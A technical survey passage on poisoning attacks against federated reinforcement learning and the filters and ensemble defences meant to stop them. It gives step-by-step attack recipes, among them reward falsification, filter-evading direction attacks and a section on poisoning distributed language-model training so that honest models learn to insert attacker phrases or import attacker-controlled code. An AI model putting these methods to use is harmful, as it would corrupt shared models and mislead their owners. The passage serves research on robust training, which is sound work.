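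Defences that leave individual uploads visible also affect filtering. Noise makes honest updates more varied, which gives an attacker more room to send false ones that look normal. The penalty on item embeddings leaves less room because it makes honest updates smaller. On MovieLens-100K with $\mu = 0.1$, the item embeddings in Fed-NCF moved about 0.5 per cent as far as they did without the penalty, by the same squared-distance measure as before. A malicious client that ignored the penalty would have far more influence than an honest one, but its large updates would also be easy to spot or clip. To do this, the server would have to read each upload, which would again expose honest users' data to its operator.

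## Poisoning an agent's environment in federated reinforcement learning

An attacker can make an FRL agent send harmful updates by falsifying the rewards it observes, as in the earlier example with two doors. Ma and colleagues described this attack in a 2023 paper on local environment poisoning. A journal version, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024), focuses on rewards and adds comparisons with other attacks.

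### The attacker's problem

The attacker replaces the true rewards $r$ that one agent observes with false rewards $\hat r$, chosen to solve

$$\min_{\hat r}\ L_A(\theta_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat r - r \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $\theta_T$ is the shared policy after the last round. In an untargeted attack, $L_A$ is that policy's return. In a targeted attack, it is the policy's distance from one the attacker has chosen. Honest agents train on their true experience, the malicious agent trains on the false rewards, and the server averages the results.

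The budget $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean norm of the reward changes in one training step. For example, changing two rewards by 0.3 and 0.4 uses up a budget of 0.5. The attacker gets a new budget at every step, so nothing limits the total change over training.

The attacker can't solve this problem exactly, because they see only their own agent's experience and the shared policy. The server receives the agents' policies but not their experience, so it can't check whether a reward is real.

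An attacker with full control of an agent could send a made-up update instead of poisoning its environment, as in the attacks covered in the next section. But the journal version also considers an outsider who tampers with an honest owner's agent and may be unable to change the updates it sends. This attacker can still give the agent false rewards. False rewards may also help a malicious owner, because an update from normal training on slightly wrong rewards is likely to look normal.

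Ma and colleagues justify the budget by saying that insiders want to avoid detection and outsiders face costs. The limit is largely voluntary for insiders, since exceeding it would only risk making their update conspicuous.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent goes right or left with equal probability, and receives a reward of 0.6 for going right and 0.4 for going left. After it tries each direction once, its update under the REINFORCE rule from the first section is a quarter of the difference between the rewards, or +0.05, which makes going right more likely.

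An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower the reward for right by 0.35 and raise the reward for left by 0.35. The agent then observes rewards of 0.25 for right and 0.75 for left, and the same training code gives an update of −0.125. The table shows the average the server computes.

| Honest agents | Malicious agents | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.038 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.008 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.006 |
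| 4 | 1 | +0.015 |

With one or two honest agents, the average is negative, so every agent starts the next round with a policy that leans left, even though the honest agents' rewards all favoured right. With three honest agents, the policy still moves right, but at an eighth of the normal speed. The budget needed to reverse the preference is about 0.14 times the number of agents, or about 14 for 100 agents.

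### Poisoning an actor-critic method

In an actor-critic method, each agent trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the agent's expected return from each state. Training makes an action more likely if its result exceeded the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, also limits how much a single update can change an action's probability. In the federated form, agents send both networks to the server, which averages the actors and the critics separately.

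The malicious agent has a public critic, which it sends to the server, and a private one, which it keeps. An untargeted attack works as follows:

1. At the start of a round, the agent copies the shared actor and critic, and uses the shared critic as its public critic. It keeps its private critic from the previous round.
2. It acts in its environment and records the true rewards.
3. It uses the true rewards and the private critic to compute $J$, the objective that normal training would increase.
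4. It shifts the rewards in the direction that lowers $J$ fastest, using the whole budget:

$$\hat r = r - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert \nabla_r J \rVert}$$

5. It trains the actor and the public critic on the false rewards, and the private critic on the true ones.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 several times, then sends the actor and the public critic to the server.

The attacker needs the private critic because the public one learns from false rewards and so gives wrong estimates of the states' values. In a test with PPO, an attack with only one critic did less damage. As described, the attack changes the rewards after the agent has collected them, so an outsider would need access to the agent's records as well as its sensors.

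How well the shortcut in step 4 works depends on $J$. If $J$ is the discounted return, one of the objectives Ma and colleagues discuss, its gradient is the list of discount factors, so step 4 lowers every reward, whichever action earned it. In the two-action example, both rewards would fall by 0.35 and the update would stay at +0.05.

Lowering every reward can still do harm when good policies make an episode last longer. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. If the attacker lowered each reward by more than 1, the agent would do best to drop the pole as soon as possible.

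Ma and colleagues also prove that poisoning one agent in one round lowers the shared policy's return if the budget is small enough and a quantity, $B$, is positive. They work out one simplified case, in which $B$ is positive if the graph of the return against the policy's weight curves upwards, or if it curves downwards very sharply (a second derivative below −1,000 at their learning rate of 0.001). Near an ordinary peak the graph curves downwards gently, so the guarantee may not cover a policy already close to its best.

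For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $J$ with an objective based on the distance to the chosen policy. The false rewards then favour the chosen actions. In the experiments, each target was a single action, such as always pushing the cart left in Cart Pole or applying no force to any of the six joints of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Ma and colleagues report that the attack worked, but they tested it only with the basic policy-gradient method, which has no critic.

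### How much damage the attack did

The experiments covered Cart Pole, InvertedPendulum (a similar balancing task), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah). Training lasted 200 rounds, usually with one malicious agent and a budget of 1.

With this budget, a single attacker could poison only very small systems. Under the basic policy-gradient method, the largest had four agents for Cart Pole and Hopper, and three for InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. Under PPO, the largest had three agents for InvertedPendulum and four for the other tasks. The attacker therefore needed to control 25 to 33 per cent of the agents. In Cart Pole, a single attacker failed in a system of five agents, but the attack kept working as the system grew from 4 agents to 100 when the share of malicious agents stayed constant.

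Both versions of the paper plot the loss of return but give no numbers for it. With the basic method, the gap between clean and poisoned training was obvious in Cart Pole but much less clear in InvertedPendulum, where returns were erratic. With PPO, the gap opened after fewer rounds.

A budget of 1 equals the most that one action can earn in Cart Pole, while an action in LunarLander can earn up to 100. But an episode can have 300 steps, and a budget of 1 spread evenly over them would change each reward by only about 0.06. With a budget of 100, one attacker could poison a system of 100 agents. Spread evenly over 300 steps, that budget would lower each reward by 5.8, turning every Cart Pole reward of 1 into a penalty of 4.8.

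The journal version compares the attack with one that subtracts a random amount between 0 and 1 from each reward. The random changes did less damage, even though over 300 steps they would have a combined length of about 10, ten times the main attack's budget. Both the random attack and VA2C-P, an attack adapted from single-agent reinforcement learning, had little effect on PPO.

The comparison leaves out AdAMInG, an earlier FRL attack. According to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), AdAMInG tunes the attacker's parameters so that the shared model gains less from honest agents. Ma and colleagues object that AdAMInG doesn't allow agents to take several training steps between uploads, which increases the amount of communication needed.

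### Weighting agents by their performance

Ma and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and weights it by its average return $\bar r_i$:

$$c_i = \frac{\bar r_i}{\sum_j \bar r_j}$$

If an honest policy earns 180 and a malicious one earns 20, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, instead of the 0.5 each would get under the plain average.

In a test with two agents, one of them malicious, the defence reduced the damage in Cart Pole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed in HalfCheetah. According to the 2023 version of the paper, even where the defence helped, the policy often remained worse than with clean training.

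When returns are negative, the formula makes the server favour worse policies. If a good policy earns −100 and a bad one earns −300, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Returns in HalfCheetah are often negative early in training, which may partly explain the failure there. Ranking the policies, or first shifting all the returns above zero, would avoid this problem.

Because the server measures the performance itself, an attacker can't report a false score. But the server needs an environment to test in. Ma and colleagues criticise other robust FRL methods for giving the server access to agents' environments, which they regard as a privacy leak. Testing in a simulator would avoid the leak, but it might undervalue an honest agent whose real environment was unusual. If agents tested their own policies instead, a malicious agent could claim any return.

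In an actor-critic system, the server tests only an agent's actor but gives its critic the same weight. A malicious agent could therefore also pass the test with a good actor while sending a false critic, which would mislead honest agents about how good their actions are in the next round. The experiments don't cover this attack because they used the basic method, which has no critic.

### Interfering only in selected states

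*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) studies an attacker who interferes in only a few states. The malicious agent observes true rewards, computes an honest update, and then adds a gradient that makes a chosen action more likely in the states where the policy is most uncertain, because small changes to the weights tend to affect behaviour most there. With two actions, the attacker would target a state where the policy gives each action a 50 per cent probability, but not one where it gives them 80 and 20 per cent.

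The agent rescales the result to the length of its honest update and keeps each coordinate close to its own past values. This attack falsifies the update instead of the environment, but its aim resembles that of targeted reward poisoning.

The table shows how much the attack reduced return when 10 of 30 agents were malicious. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm. FedPG-BR is a filter designed for FRL.

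| Aggregation rule | LunarLander | Acrobot | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −57 | 351 | 2 |
| Median | 434 | 285 | 43 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 313 | 6 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 | 71 | 114 |

In LunarLander, the attack severely degraded the policy under all three robust rules, but under the plain average the attacked policy performed better than the clean one. The attack also had almost no effect in Cart Pole under the plain average or the trimmed mean.

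Limited evidence suggests that an attacker does more damage by interfering in uncertain states than in random ones. In a LunarLander test with the agents split into groups, interfering in about 6 per cent of states, chosen for uncertainty, lowered the score by 219 on average, compared with 116 for about 7 per cent chosen at random. But random choice did more damage in one of the three test settings.

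Zheng and Chen tried two defences that look for suspicious patterns in the updates. One, which compares the direction of each update with the median, rejected only about a third of the malicious updates. The other, which accumulates evidence over several rounds, flagged about 98 per cent of malicious updates but also 23 to 32 per cent of honest ones, and some damage remained. The researchers suggest also monitoring how agents behave in particular states, which would require access to experience that FRL is meant to keep private.

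They also cite a 2025 attack, critical path poisoning, that alters only the most important parts of the model.

### Backdoors

An unusual movement by another car could trigger a backdoor in a driving policy. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested three backdoor attacks designed for reinforcement learning: BackdooRL, BadRL and MARNet. In their system, ten agents, two of them malicious by default, learn to control vehicles in a highway simulation based on real traffic. The attacker can alter the simulated environments as well as the updates.

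The paper that proposes SecApp reports that this defence outperformed existing ones across 13 attacks, including the three backdoors. SecApp keeps only gradients close to a central one, so it filters agents' updates without testing how their policies drive.

Their main measure of safety is the share of more than 50,000 simulated scenarios that end without a collision, and they cite 99.95 per cent as the minimum for deployment. A policy with a backdoor could pass this test. If it crashed only when its trigger appeared, and that happened in 5 of 50,000 scenarios, it would still score 99.99 per cent. The ten test episodes in Ma and colleagues' defence would be even less likely to include the trigger.

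### Poisoned answers in language-model training

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a related attack on language models that several computers train together by reinforcement learning. The computers exchange written answers instead of model updates, so this is not FRL in the usual sense. Because each computer scores the answers it receives, an attacker can't falsify the rewards.

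The attacker instead adds unwanted content to answers that earn a high reward. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward for answers to the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. Every word in the answer gets the same advantage, including any the attacker added.

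With one malicious model among four, the honest models learned to insert a chosen phrase in almost all their answers within about 40 training iterations. The attack's success rate reached about 90 per cent for a false sum (2 + 2 = 5) and just over 50 per cent for code that imports a library the attacker could control. Another attack more than doubled the length of the answers. The main experiments used small models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the researchers report that the attack also works on larger ones.

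Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences. A computer can check how probable each answer is under its own model, which works best when all the models are the same. It can also ask another language model to judge the answer. The defences stopped every attack except the one that lengthens answers, because a correct, honest answer can also be long. Stopping that attack requires a length limit suited to the task.

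## Filtering malicious policy updates, and the ensemble defence that followed

A server that never sees agents' experience can still compare their updates and reject those that are far from the rest. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) builds such a filter into a method called FedPG-BR, which it presents as the first federated reinforcement learning method with a proof that training converges even when some agents are malicious. Fang and colleagues later got malicious updates past the filter by changing the direction of the average update instead of moving it as far as possible. Their defence trains several policies separately and chooses each action by a vote among them.

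### How FedPG-BR filters updates

Once the agents have sent their policy gradients, the server compares them using a distance $D$:

1. For each update, it counts how many updates lie within $D$, including the update itself. An update becomes a candidate if the count is more than half the number of agents.
2. It averages the candidates and takes the candidate nearest to that average as the centre.
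3. It accepts every update within $D$ of the centre and averages the accepted ones.

In the first section's example, the updates were 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100. If $D$ is 0.5, the four honest updates become candidates and the centre is 1.0. The server accepts all four and rejects 100, so the result is the average of the honest updates.

The right value of $D$ depends on $\sigma$, the largest distance between the gradient from a single trajectory and the true policy gradient. The server first tries a narrow distance,

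$$D = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}}, \qquad V = 2\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

where $K$ is the number of agents, $B$ is the number of trajectories each one plays, and $\delta$ limits the chance that an honest update falls outside. If the server accepts fewer updates than there should be honest agents, it starts again with $D = 2\sigma$, since no two honest updates can be farther apart than that. It therefore needs estimates of both $\sigma$ and the share of malicious agents.

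### Why noise weakens the filter

Honest updates in reinforcement learning can differ a lot by chance, so a filter that accepts them all may also have to accept harmful ones. In the earlier example with two doors, the true gradient was 0.05, but an honest agent that played one trajectory sent 0.3, −0.2 or 0.05. In that example, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and $D$ must be 0.5 to cover the honest range.

Suppose there are seven honest agents. Two send an update of 0.3, two send −0.2 and three send 0.05, so their average is 0.05. Three malicious agents each send −0.45. The server accepts all ten updates, and their average is −0.1, so the policy moves towards the wrong door.

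If every agent plays 100 trajectories instead, the honest updates are all close to 0.05. With $\delta = 0.6$, the value in Fan and colleagues' experiments, the narrow distance is about 0.13. The malicious agents then cannot send updates much below −0.08, so the average stays positive, at about 0.01, and the policy still improves, though more slowly.

Playing more trajectories is expensive, particularly for robots or vehicles. FedPG-BR therefore uses a variance-reduced policy gradient, which lets the server take several steps for each round of uploads. The server has its own copy of the environment and plays a few trajectories there before each step. It uses them to estimate how the gradient has changed since the start of the round:

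$$v_n = \mu + \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j \mid \theta_n) - \omega_j\, g(\tau_j \mid \theta_0)\Big], \qquad \omega_j = \frac{p(\tau_j \mid \theta_0)}{p(\tau_j \mid \theta_n)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the accepted updates, $\theta_0$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\theta_n$ is the current policy and $g$ is the gradient from one trajectory. The server samples its $b$ trajectories with the current policy, and the weight $\omega_j$ corrects for this by dividing each trajectory's probability under $\theta_0$ by its probability under $\theta_n$. A trajectory with probability 0.2 under $\theta_0$ and 0.4 under $\theta_n$ has a weight of 0.5.

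Suppose the agents' average is 0.05 and the server's trajectories give 0.08 for the current policy and 0.10 for the old one. The server then steps by 0.05 + 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.03, times the learning rate. The server's two estimates come from the same trajectories, so much of the chance variation cancels out.

Fan and colleagues regard controlling the variance as the key to their filter. But only larger batches make the agents' uploads more alike, because the server applies its variance correction after filtering. The correction helps indirectly by getting more use out of each batch.

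### What FedPG-BR guarantees

The proof covers any attack by fewer than half of the agents. It shows that the expected squared length of the gradient at the final policy falls to a chosen level $\epsilon$ after each agent has played a number of trajectories of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}} + \frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share. With no malicious agents, eight agents would each need about a quarter as many trajectories as one agent training alone. If 30 per cent are malicious, the second term adds about a fifth of the single agent's total, ignoring the constants that the formula leaves out. Recruiting more agents shrinks the first term but not the second.

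The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- All honest agents have the same environment, and the server is trustworthy.
- No honest trajectory gives a gradient farther than $\sigma$ from the true one.
- The policy changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights $\omega_j$ have limited variance.

A policy can have a small gradient without being good. In the two-door example, a policy that almost never tries the better door has a gradient near zero. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024) aims for the stronger result of convergence to a global optimum.

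The proof also has a gap, because the centre can be more than $\sigma$ from the true gradient. The proof assumes it never is, and concludes that the wider filter never rejects an honest update. Suppose the true gradient is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1. Six honest agents send 1 and one sends −1, while three malicious agents send 3, 3 and 1.4. All ten are candidates, their average is 1.24, and the centre is the malicious 1.4. The server then accepts only updates between −0.6 and 3.4, which excludes the honest −1. Widening the final acceptance distance to $4\sigma$ would fix this, but would also let in malicious updates up to $7\sigma$ from the true gradient. Fan and colleagues adapted their proof from one with these looser limits, so the guarantee probably holds with larger constants.

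The experiments also violate the theorem's requirement that $\delta$ be at most $1/(5KB)$. For ten agents playing 16 trajectories each, roughly the Cart Pole setting, the limit is 0.00125, far below the 0.6 used. With $\delta$ at 0.00125, the distance meant to be narrower would be about $2.2\sigma$, which is wider than the fallback.

### Tests with three malicious agents out of ten

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on Cart Pole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, running each experiment ten times. The three malicious agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or sent their honest gradient multiplied by −2.5. In all three environments, FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents and clearly better than one agent training alone.

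Without the filter, two federated policy-gradient methods did worse than a single agent. When the malicious agents acted at random, both methods failed to learn at all. Broken hardware could cause random actions as easily as an attacker could, so the same failure could happen without an attack.

FedPG-BR also withstood *A Little Is Enough*, which keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones, and an attack by agents who knew how the filter worked. In the second attack, the agents estimated the honest average and the spread from their own gradients, then added three times the spread to the average. As the paper describes it, this attack adds the same amount to every coordinate regardless of the honest gradient's direction, so it isn't aimed at lowering the return. The experiments also left out the median and other robust rules, so they don't show whether FedPG-BR's filter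 is better than simpler ones.

### Changing the direction of the average

Many attacks on federated learning try to move the server's result as far as possible from its honest value. But a long move can be harmless if it goes in the direction in which the policy should be learning anyway. Fang and colleagues' Normalized attack instead maximises

$$\left\lVert \frac{A}{\lVert A \rVert} - \frac{A'}{\lVert A' \rVert} \right\rVert$$

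where $A$ is the server's combined update without the attack and $A'$ is the one with it. Dividing each by its length leaves only the direction. The result is 0 if the two updates point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

Suppose seven honest agents all send (0.2, 0), and the filter accepts anything within a distance of 1. Three malicious agents have several options:

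| Each malicious agent sends | Distance from the honest updates | New average | Distance the average moves | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0° |
| (0.2, 1) | 1 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.3 | 56° |
| (−0.8, 0) | 1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 180° |

FedPG-BR would accept all three updates because it measures only distance. An attacker who maximised distance would have no reason to prefer one over another, even though the first speeds up learning and the third reverses it.

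The attack is strongest when the honest gradient is short compared with the filter's range. If the honest agents sent (2, 0), the three malicious agents could turn the average by at most about 9 degrees.

With thousands of weights, the attacker can't list the options like this. Rules such as FedPG-BR also make sudden accept-or-reject decisions, which rules out ordinary gradient methods. The attacker therefore searches in two stages:

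1. **Direction.** The attacker takes the honest result, scaled to length 1, and adds $\lambda\Delta$. By default, $\Delta$ has −1 wherever the agents' average is positive and +1 wherever it is negative. The attacker runs the server's rule with different values of $\lambda$, raising $\lambda$ when the angle grows and lowering it otherwise, in ever smaller steps.
2. **Length.** The attacker keeps the direction and searches for the best length in the same way.

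For example, if the honest result is (0.6, 0.8), then $\Delta$ is (−1, −1). With $\lambda = 1$, the malicious update is (−0.4, −0.2), which points about 153 degrees away from the honest one. The second stage then scales the update so that this direction has as much influence as possible after filtering.

By default, the attacker knows every agent's update and the server's rule. An attacker who knows only the malicious agents' updates can use them to estimate the honest result, but still needs to know the rule, a limitation Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

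### Training several policies and taking a vote

The ensemble defence assigns each agent to a group by hashing its ID, a fixed calculation that spreads the agents across the groups. Each group trains its own policy, and the server combines updates within each group using a robust rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. After training, each policy receives the current state and chooses an action. If the actions are discrete, such as left and right, the ensemble takes the action with the most votes.

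Separate training has a particular advantage in reinforcement learning. When all agents share one policy, a malicious update affects what every honest agent experiences in the next round, whereas in the ensemble it affects only the attacker's own group.

Suppose that, without an attack, action $x$ gets $v_x$ votes in some state and the runner-up $y$ gets $v_y$. Each malicious agent belongs to one group, so $m$ malicious agents can corrupt at most $m$ policies. The worst a corrupted policy can do is switch its vote from $x$ to $y$, which reduces the lead by two. The vote therefore tolerates

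$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{v_x - v_y - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious agents, where $t$ is 1 if $y$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With five policies and two actions, a 5–0 vote tolerates two malicious agents, because the result is still 3–2 after two policies switch. A 4–1 vote tolerates one, and a 3–2 vote tolerates none.

This result holds however the malicious agents behave, because it assumes that a single malicious agent can control its group's whole vote. It therefore covers reward poisoning, such as Ma and colleagues' attack. Fang and colleagues left this out of their experiments because they think manipulating rewards is often impractical.

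However, the guarantee applies to one state at a time. When the Cart Pole is nearly balanced, pushing left or right may be about equally good, so even clean policies could split 3–2. A single malicious agent might then change the action and send the system into different states. The theorem doesn't directly limit how much this could reduce the return.

The theorem also covers at most two malicious agents when there are five groups, while Fang and colleagues' main tests use five groups with nine malicious agents out of 30. Tolerating nine would take at least 19 groups, most of them with only one or two agents.

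The defence works better than the theorem suggests because a single malicious agent usually can't take over a group of six that uses a robust rule. If that rule is the median, it takes three. With equal-sized groups chosen at random, the chance that at least three groups contain three or more malicious agents is about 0.6 per cent when there are nine malicious agents in total, and about 34 per cent when there are 12. Fang and colleagues report that the defence still worked on Cart Pole with 40 per cent malicious agents, but this may have depended on how the hash divided them.

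An attacker who can choose agents' IDs could try different ones until three malicious agents landed in each of three groups. The server could prevent this by adding a secret number to the hash or assigning groups at random.

### Continuous actions

Some policies output a number, such as how hard to push a cart, and five policies will rarely output exactly the same one. The ensemble then takes the geometric median of the actions. For $m$ malicious agents, fewer than half the number of groups $K$, Fang and colleagues prove that the attack can move the chosen action by at most

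$$\frac{2w(K-m)}{K-2m}$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between any clean policy's action and the clean result. With five groups, the limit is about $2.7w$ for one malicious agent and $6w$ for two.

Suppose the clean policies would push with forces of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The result is 1.2 and $w$ is 0.2, so two malicious agents could change the force by at most 1.2. The actual change is likely to be much smaller. For example, replacing the two lowest values with 100 would raise the result only to 1.4. If the clean policies disagreed widely, though, the limit would be too loose to be useful.

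The final step must be robust even if every group uses a robust rule. In the same example, the average would be 40.8. A trimmed mean that dropped one value from each end would still give 34.2, because one of the two false values would remain. Fang and colleagues found that using either method for the final step made the ensemble vulnerable on Inverted Pendulum.

### How the ensemble performed

Fang and colleagues used Cart Pole, where the maximum return is 500, Lunar Lander, and Inverted Pendulum, where it is 1,000. They compared the Normalized attack with four others:

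- random actions;
- random noise with a variance of 1,000;
- the Trim attack, which distorts each coordinate separately;
- the Shejwalkar attack, which maximises the distance the result moves.

Only the Normalized attack substantially damaged FedPG-BR in all three environments. The table shows some of the returns when 30 per cent of agents were malicious.

| Environment and rule | Attack | No attack | One policy, attacked | Five policies, attacked |
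|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, FedPG-BR | Normalized | 500 | 101.4 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander, median | Normalized | 219.3 | −33.3 | similar to the plain average without an attack |
| Inverted Pendulum, trimmed mean | Random actions | 1,000 | 152.7 | 1,000 |

An attacker who knew only the malicious agents' updates still reduced FedPG-BR's return on Cart Pole to 242.6. Starting the attack halfway through training also worked. Fang and colleagues tested the attack with its first stage, its second stage or the scaling to length 1 removed, and found the full version the most effective overall.

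With a single policy, the geometric median and FLAME also each failed against at least one attack on Cart Pole. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, so its failure suggests that checking direction isn't enough by itself.

In the ensemble, all the robust rules withstood every attack tested, with returns close to what the plain average achieved without an attack. The plain average remained vulnerable even there, because one malicious agent is enough to ruin a group's policy. The defence also worked on Cart Pole with three, five or seven groups, and with up to 90 agents.

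The researchers added random noise to the rewards to imitate agents with different environments. The attack reduced FedPG-BR's return to below 100, while the ensemble still performed well. But real differences between environments, such as one robot working on ice and another on carpet, would not average out over many steps, as random noise tends to. A filter could wrongly flag an agent in an unusual environment as malicious, and a group with several such agents might learn a different policy from the other groups.

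### The cost of several policies

Each agent does about as much work as before because it trains in only one group, but each policy learns from fewer agents' data. In the Cart Pole tests, 30 agents played 5,000 trajectories each, so a single shared policy could learn from 150,000 trajectories, while each of the five policies learned from about 30,000.

As a rough estimate from FedPG-BR's formula, a group of six agents needs about 2.9 times as many trajectories per agent as a group of 30 to reach the same $\epsilon$ when no agents are malicious. The experiments probably understate the disadvantage of smaller groups, because Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum are easy enough for both arrangements to reach the maximum return.

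The device that uses the trained system must store five policies and run all of them for every action. This adds little computation for Cart Pole, whose network has fewer than 400 weights, but it could be a problem for a large network on a small robot. If the groups use FedPG-BR, the server must also sample its own trajectories for each policy.

Using more groups lets the ensemble tolerate more corrupted policies, but each group has less data and is easier to take over. With seven groups, a unanimous vote tolerates three corrupted policies instead of two, but 30 agents form groups of only four or five. With median aggregation, two malicious agents are enough to corrupt a group of four.

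### Other filters and what filtering can't cover

FedPG-BR doesn't extend directly to deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. With such policies, a trajectory from the current policy may be impossible under the old one. The weight $\omega_j$ would then be zero, and the server's correction would no longer work as intended. Fan and colleagues leave other ways of training policies to future work.

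*MMPG* (Cao and Lai, 2025) uses the median for policy gradients in cooperative reinforcement learning, where several agents work towards a common goal. *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani) considers defences at the level of individual clients. Other papers seek guarantees for Q-learning (*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, 2026) and for training without a server (*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, 2024).

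Critical-parameter analysis, a defence from general federated learning, identifies which weights matter most in each client's model. In image classifiers, poisoning disturbed the most and least important weights more than honest training did, and checking for this added only about 10 per cent to the processing time. The method might catch an update whose overall length and distance look normal. But honest agents that explore different parts of an environment may rely on different weights, so it would need separate testing on policies.

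These filters all act during training, but a compromised agent can also misbehave afterwards. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team in which some members secretly replace the actions assigned to them. Screening messages doesn't help, because the actions themselves do the damage. They prove that a learner that sees only the planned actions, the rewards and the resulting states can't always tell how safe its policy is, because an attacker can hold back and make a vulnerable system's record look the same as a safe one's. The ensemble has a similar limit, because a compromised robot can ignore the vote even when it selects the right action.

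## Robust Q-learning and training without a server

FedPG-BR is proven to find a policy with a small gradient, but such a policy can still be poor. Two Q-learning methods from 2026, Robust Fed-Q and Robust Async-Fed-Q, have a stronger guarantee. The server's table of Q-values approaches the optimal one as the honest agents collect more data, even if a small share of the agents send false reports.

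### Robust Fed-Q

Ordinary Q-learning updates its table after every step, using only the next state the agent reached. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and is equally likely to lead to a state whose highest Q-value is 3 or to one where it is 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a single step gives a target of 3.7 or 1.9, although the correct target is 2.8. Honest agents that report such targets disagree widely, so an adversarial agent can report a false target without standing out.

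Robust Fed-Q, which *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* introduces, reduces this disagreement before the server combines the reports. It divides training into epochs, each with four steps:

1. The server sends every agent the current table.
2. Each agent draws many next states for every combination of state and action, and estimates the transition probabilities from how often each next state came up. It doesn't change the table.
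3. The agent uses these probabilities to compute a target for each combination, and sends the targets to the server.
4. The server combines the agents' targets with a robust rule and moves its table part of the way towards the result.

Step 2 is model-based learning, because the agent builds a model of its environment. Step 4 is the usual model-free correction of a Q-table. If an agent in the example draws 100 next states and reaches the better one 54 times, its target is 1 + 0.9 × (0.54 × 3 + 0.46 × 1) ≈ 2.87. The standard deviation of the honest targets falls from 0.9 to 0.09. Since the table stays fixed during the epoch, averaging the 100 single-step targets gives the same target, so the agent doesn't have to store a model.

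### Median-of-means with nine reports

The robust rule is median-of-means, in which the server divides the reports into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the averages. Suppose seven honest agents report 2.7, 2.9, 2.8, 2.6, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.9, and two adversarial agents report 100. The plain average of all nine reports is 24.4. The table shows three ways to form the buckets.

| Buckets | Bucket averages | Median |
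|---|---|---|
| (2.7, 2.9, 2.8), (2.6, 3.0, 2.8), (2.9, 100, 100) | 2.8, 2.8, 67.6 | 2.8 |
| (2.7, 2.9, 2.8), (2.6, 3.0, 100), (2.8, 2.9, 100) | 2.8, 35.2, 35.2 | 35.2 |
| (2.7, 2.9), (2.8, 2.6), (3.0, 100), (2.8, 100), (2.9) | 2.8, 2.7, 51.5, 51.4, 2.9 | 2.9 |

Three buckets work only if both false reports land in the same one. Five are enough for two adversarial agents, because most buckets contain no false reports when there are more than twice as many buckets as adversarial agents. Larger buckets average out more of the honest agents' noise, but the same number of agents then fills fewer buckets.

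This is the same rule as in the compromise described earlier for recommenders, so it could in principle work alongside secure aggregation.

The proof uses many more buckets than the minimum. It needs eight for each adversarial agent, plus a number that grows slowly with the size of the table and the length of training. It also needs at least two agents per bucket, so fewer than one agent in 16 can be adversarial.

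### Communication and error in Robust Fed-Q

The agents communicate once per epoch, and the number of epochs is of order $\log(NT)/(1-\gamma)$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of draws each agent makes for each state-action pair. With 1,000 agents, 25,000 draws and $\gamma = 0.5$, 69 epochs would be enough if the server moved its table about halfway to the target each time. With exact targets, each update would then remove about a quarter of the remaining error, and all 69 together would leave less than a ten-millionth of the starting error. More frequent updates would gain little, so the method uses the draws to make each update more accurate.

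With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, no entry in the final table is wrong by more than an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}} + \frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the adversarial share. This leaves out logarithms, the size of the rewards and a negligible term for the starting table.

The first term is chance error, which shrinks with more agents or more data. The second is the error the adversaries add. If their share of the agents stays the same, recruiting more agents doesn't reduce the second term, but collecting more data from each agent does, because the honest reports move closer together and leave less room for false ones. With 5 per cent adversaries, even an unlimited number of agents can't bring the bound below $0.22/\sqrt{T}$, which 20 honest agents could achieve by themselves.

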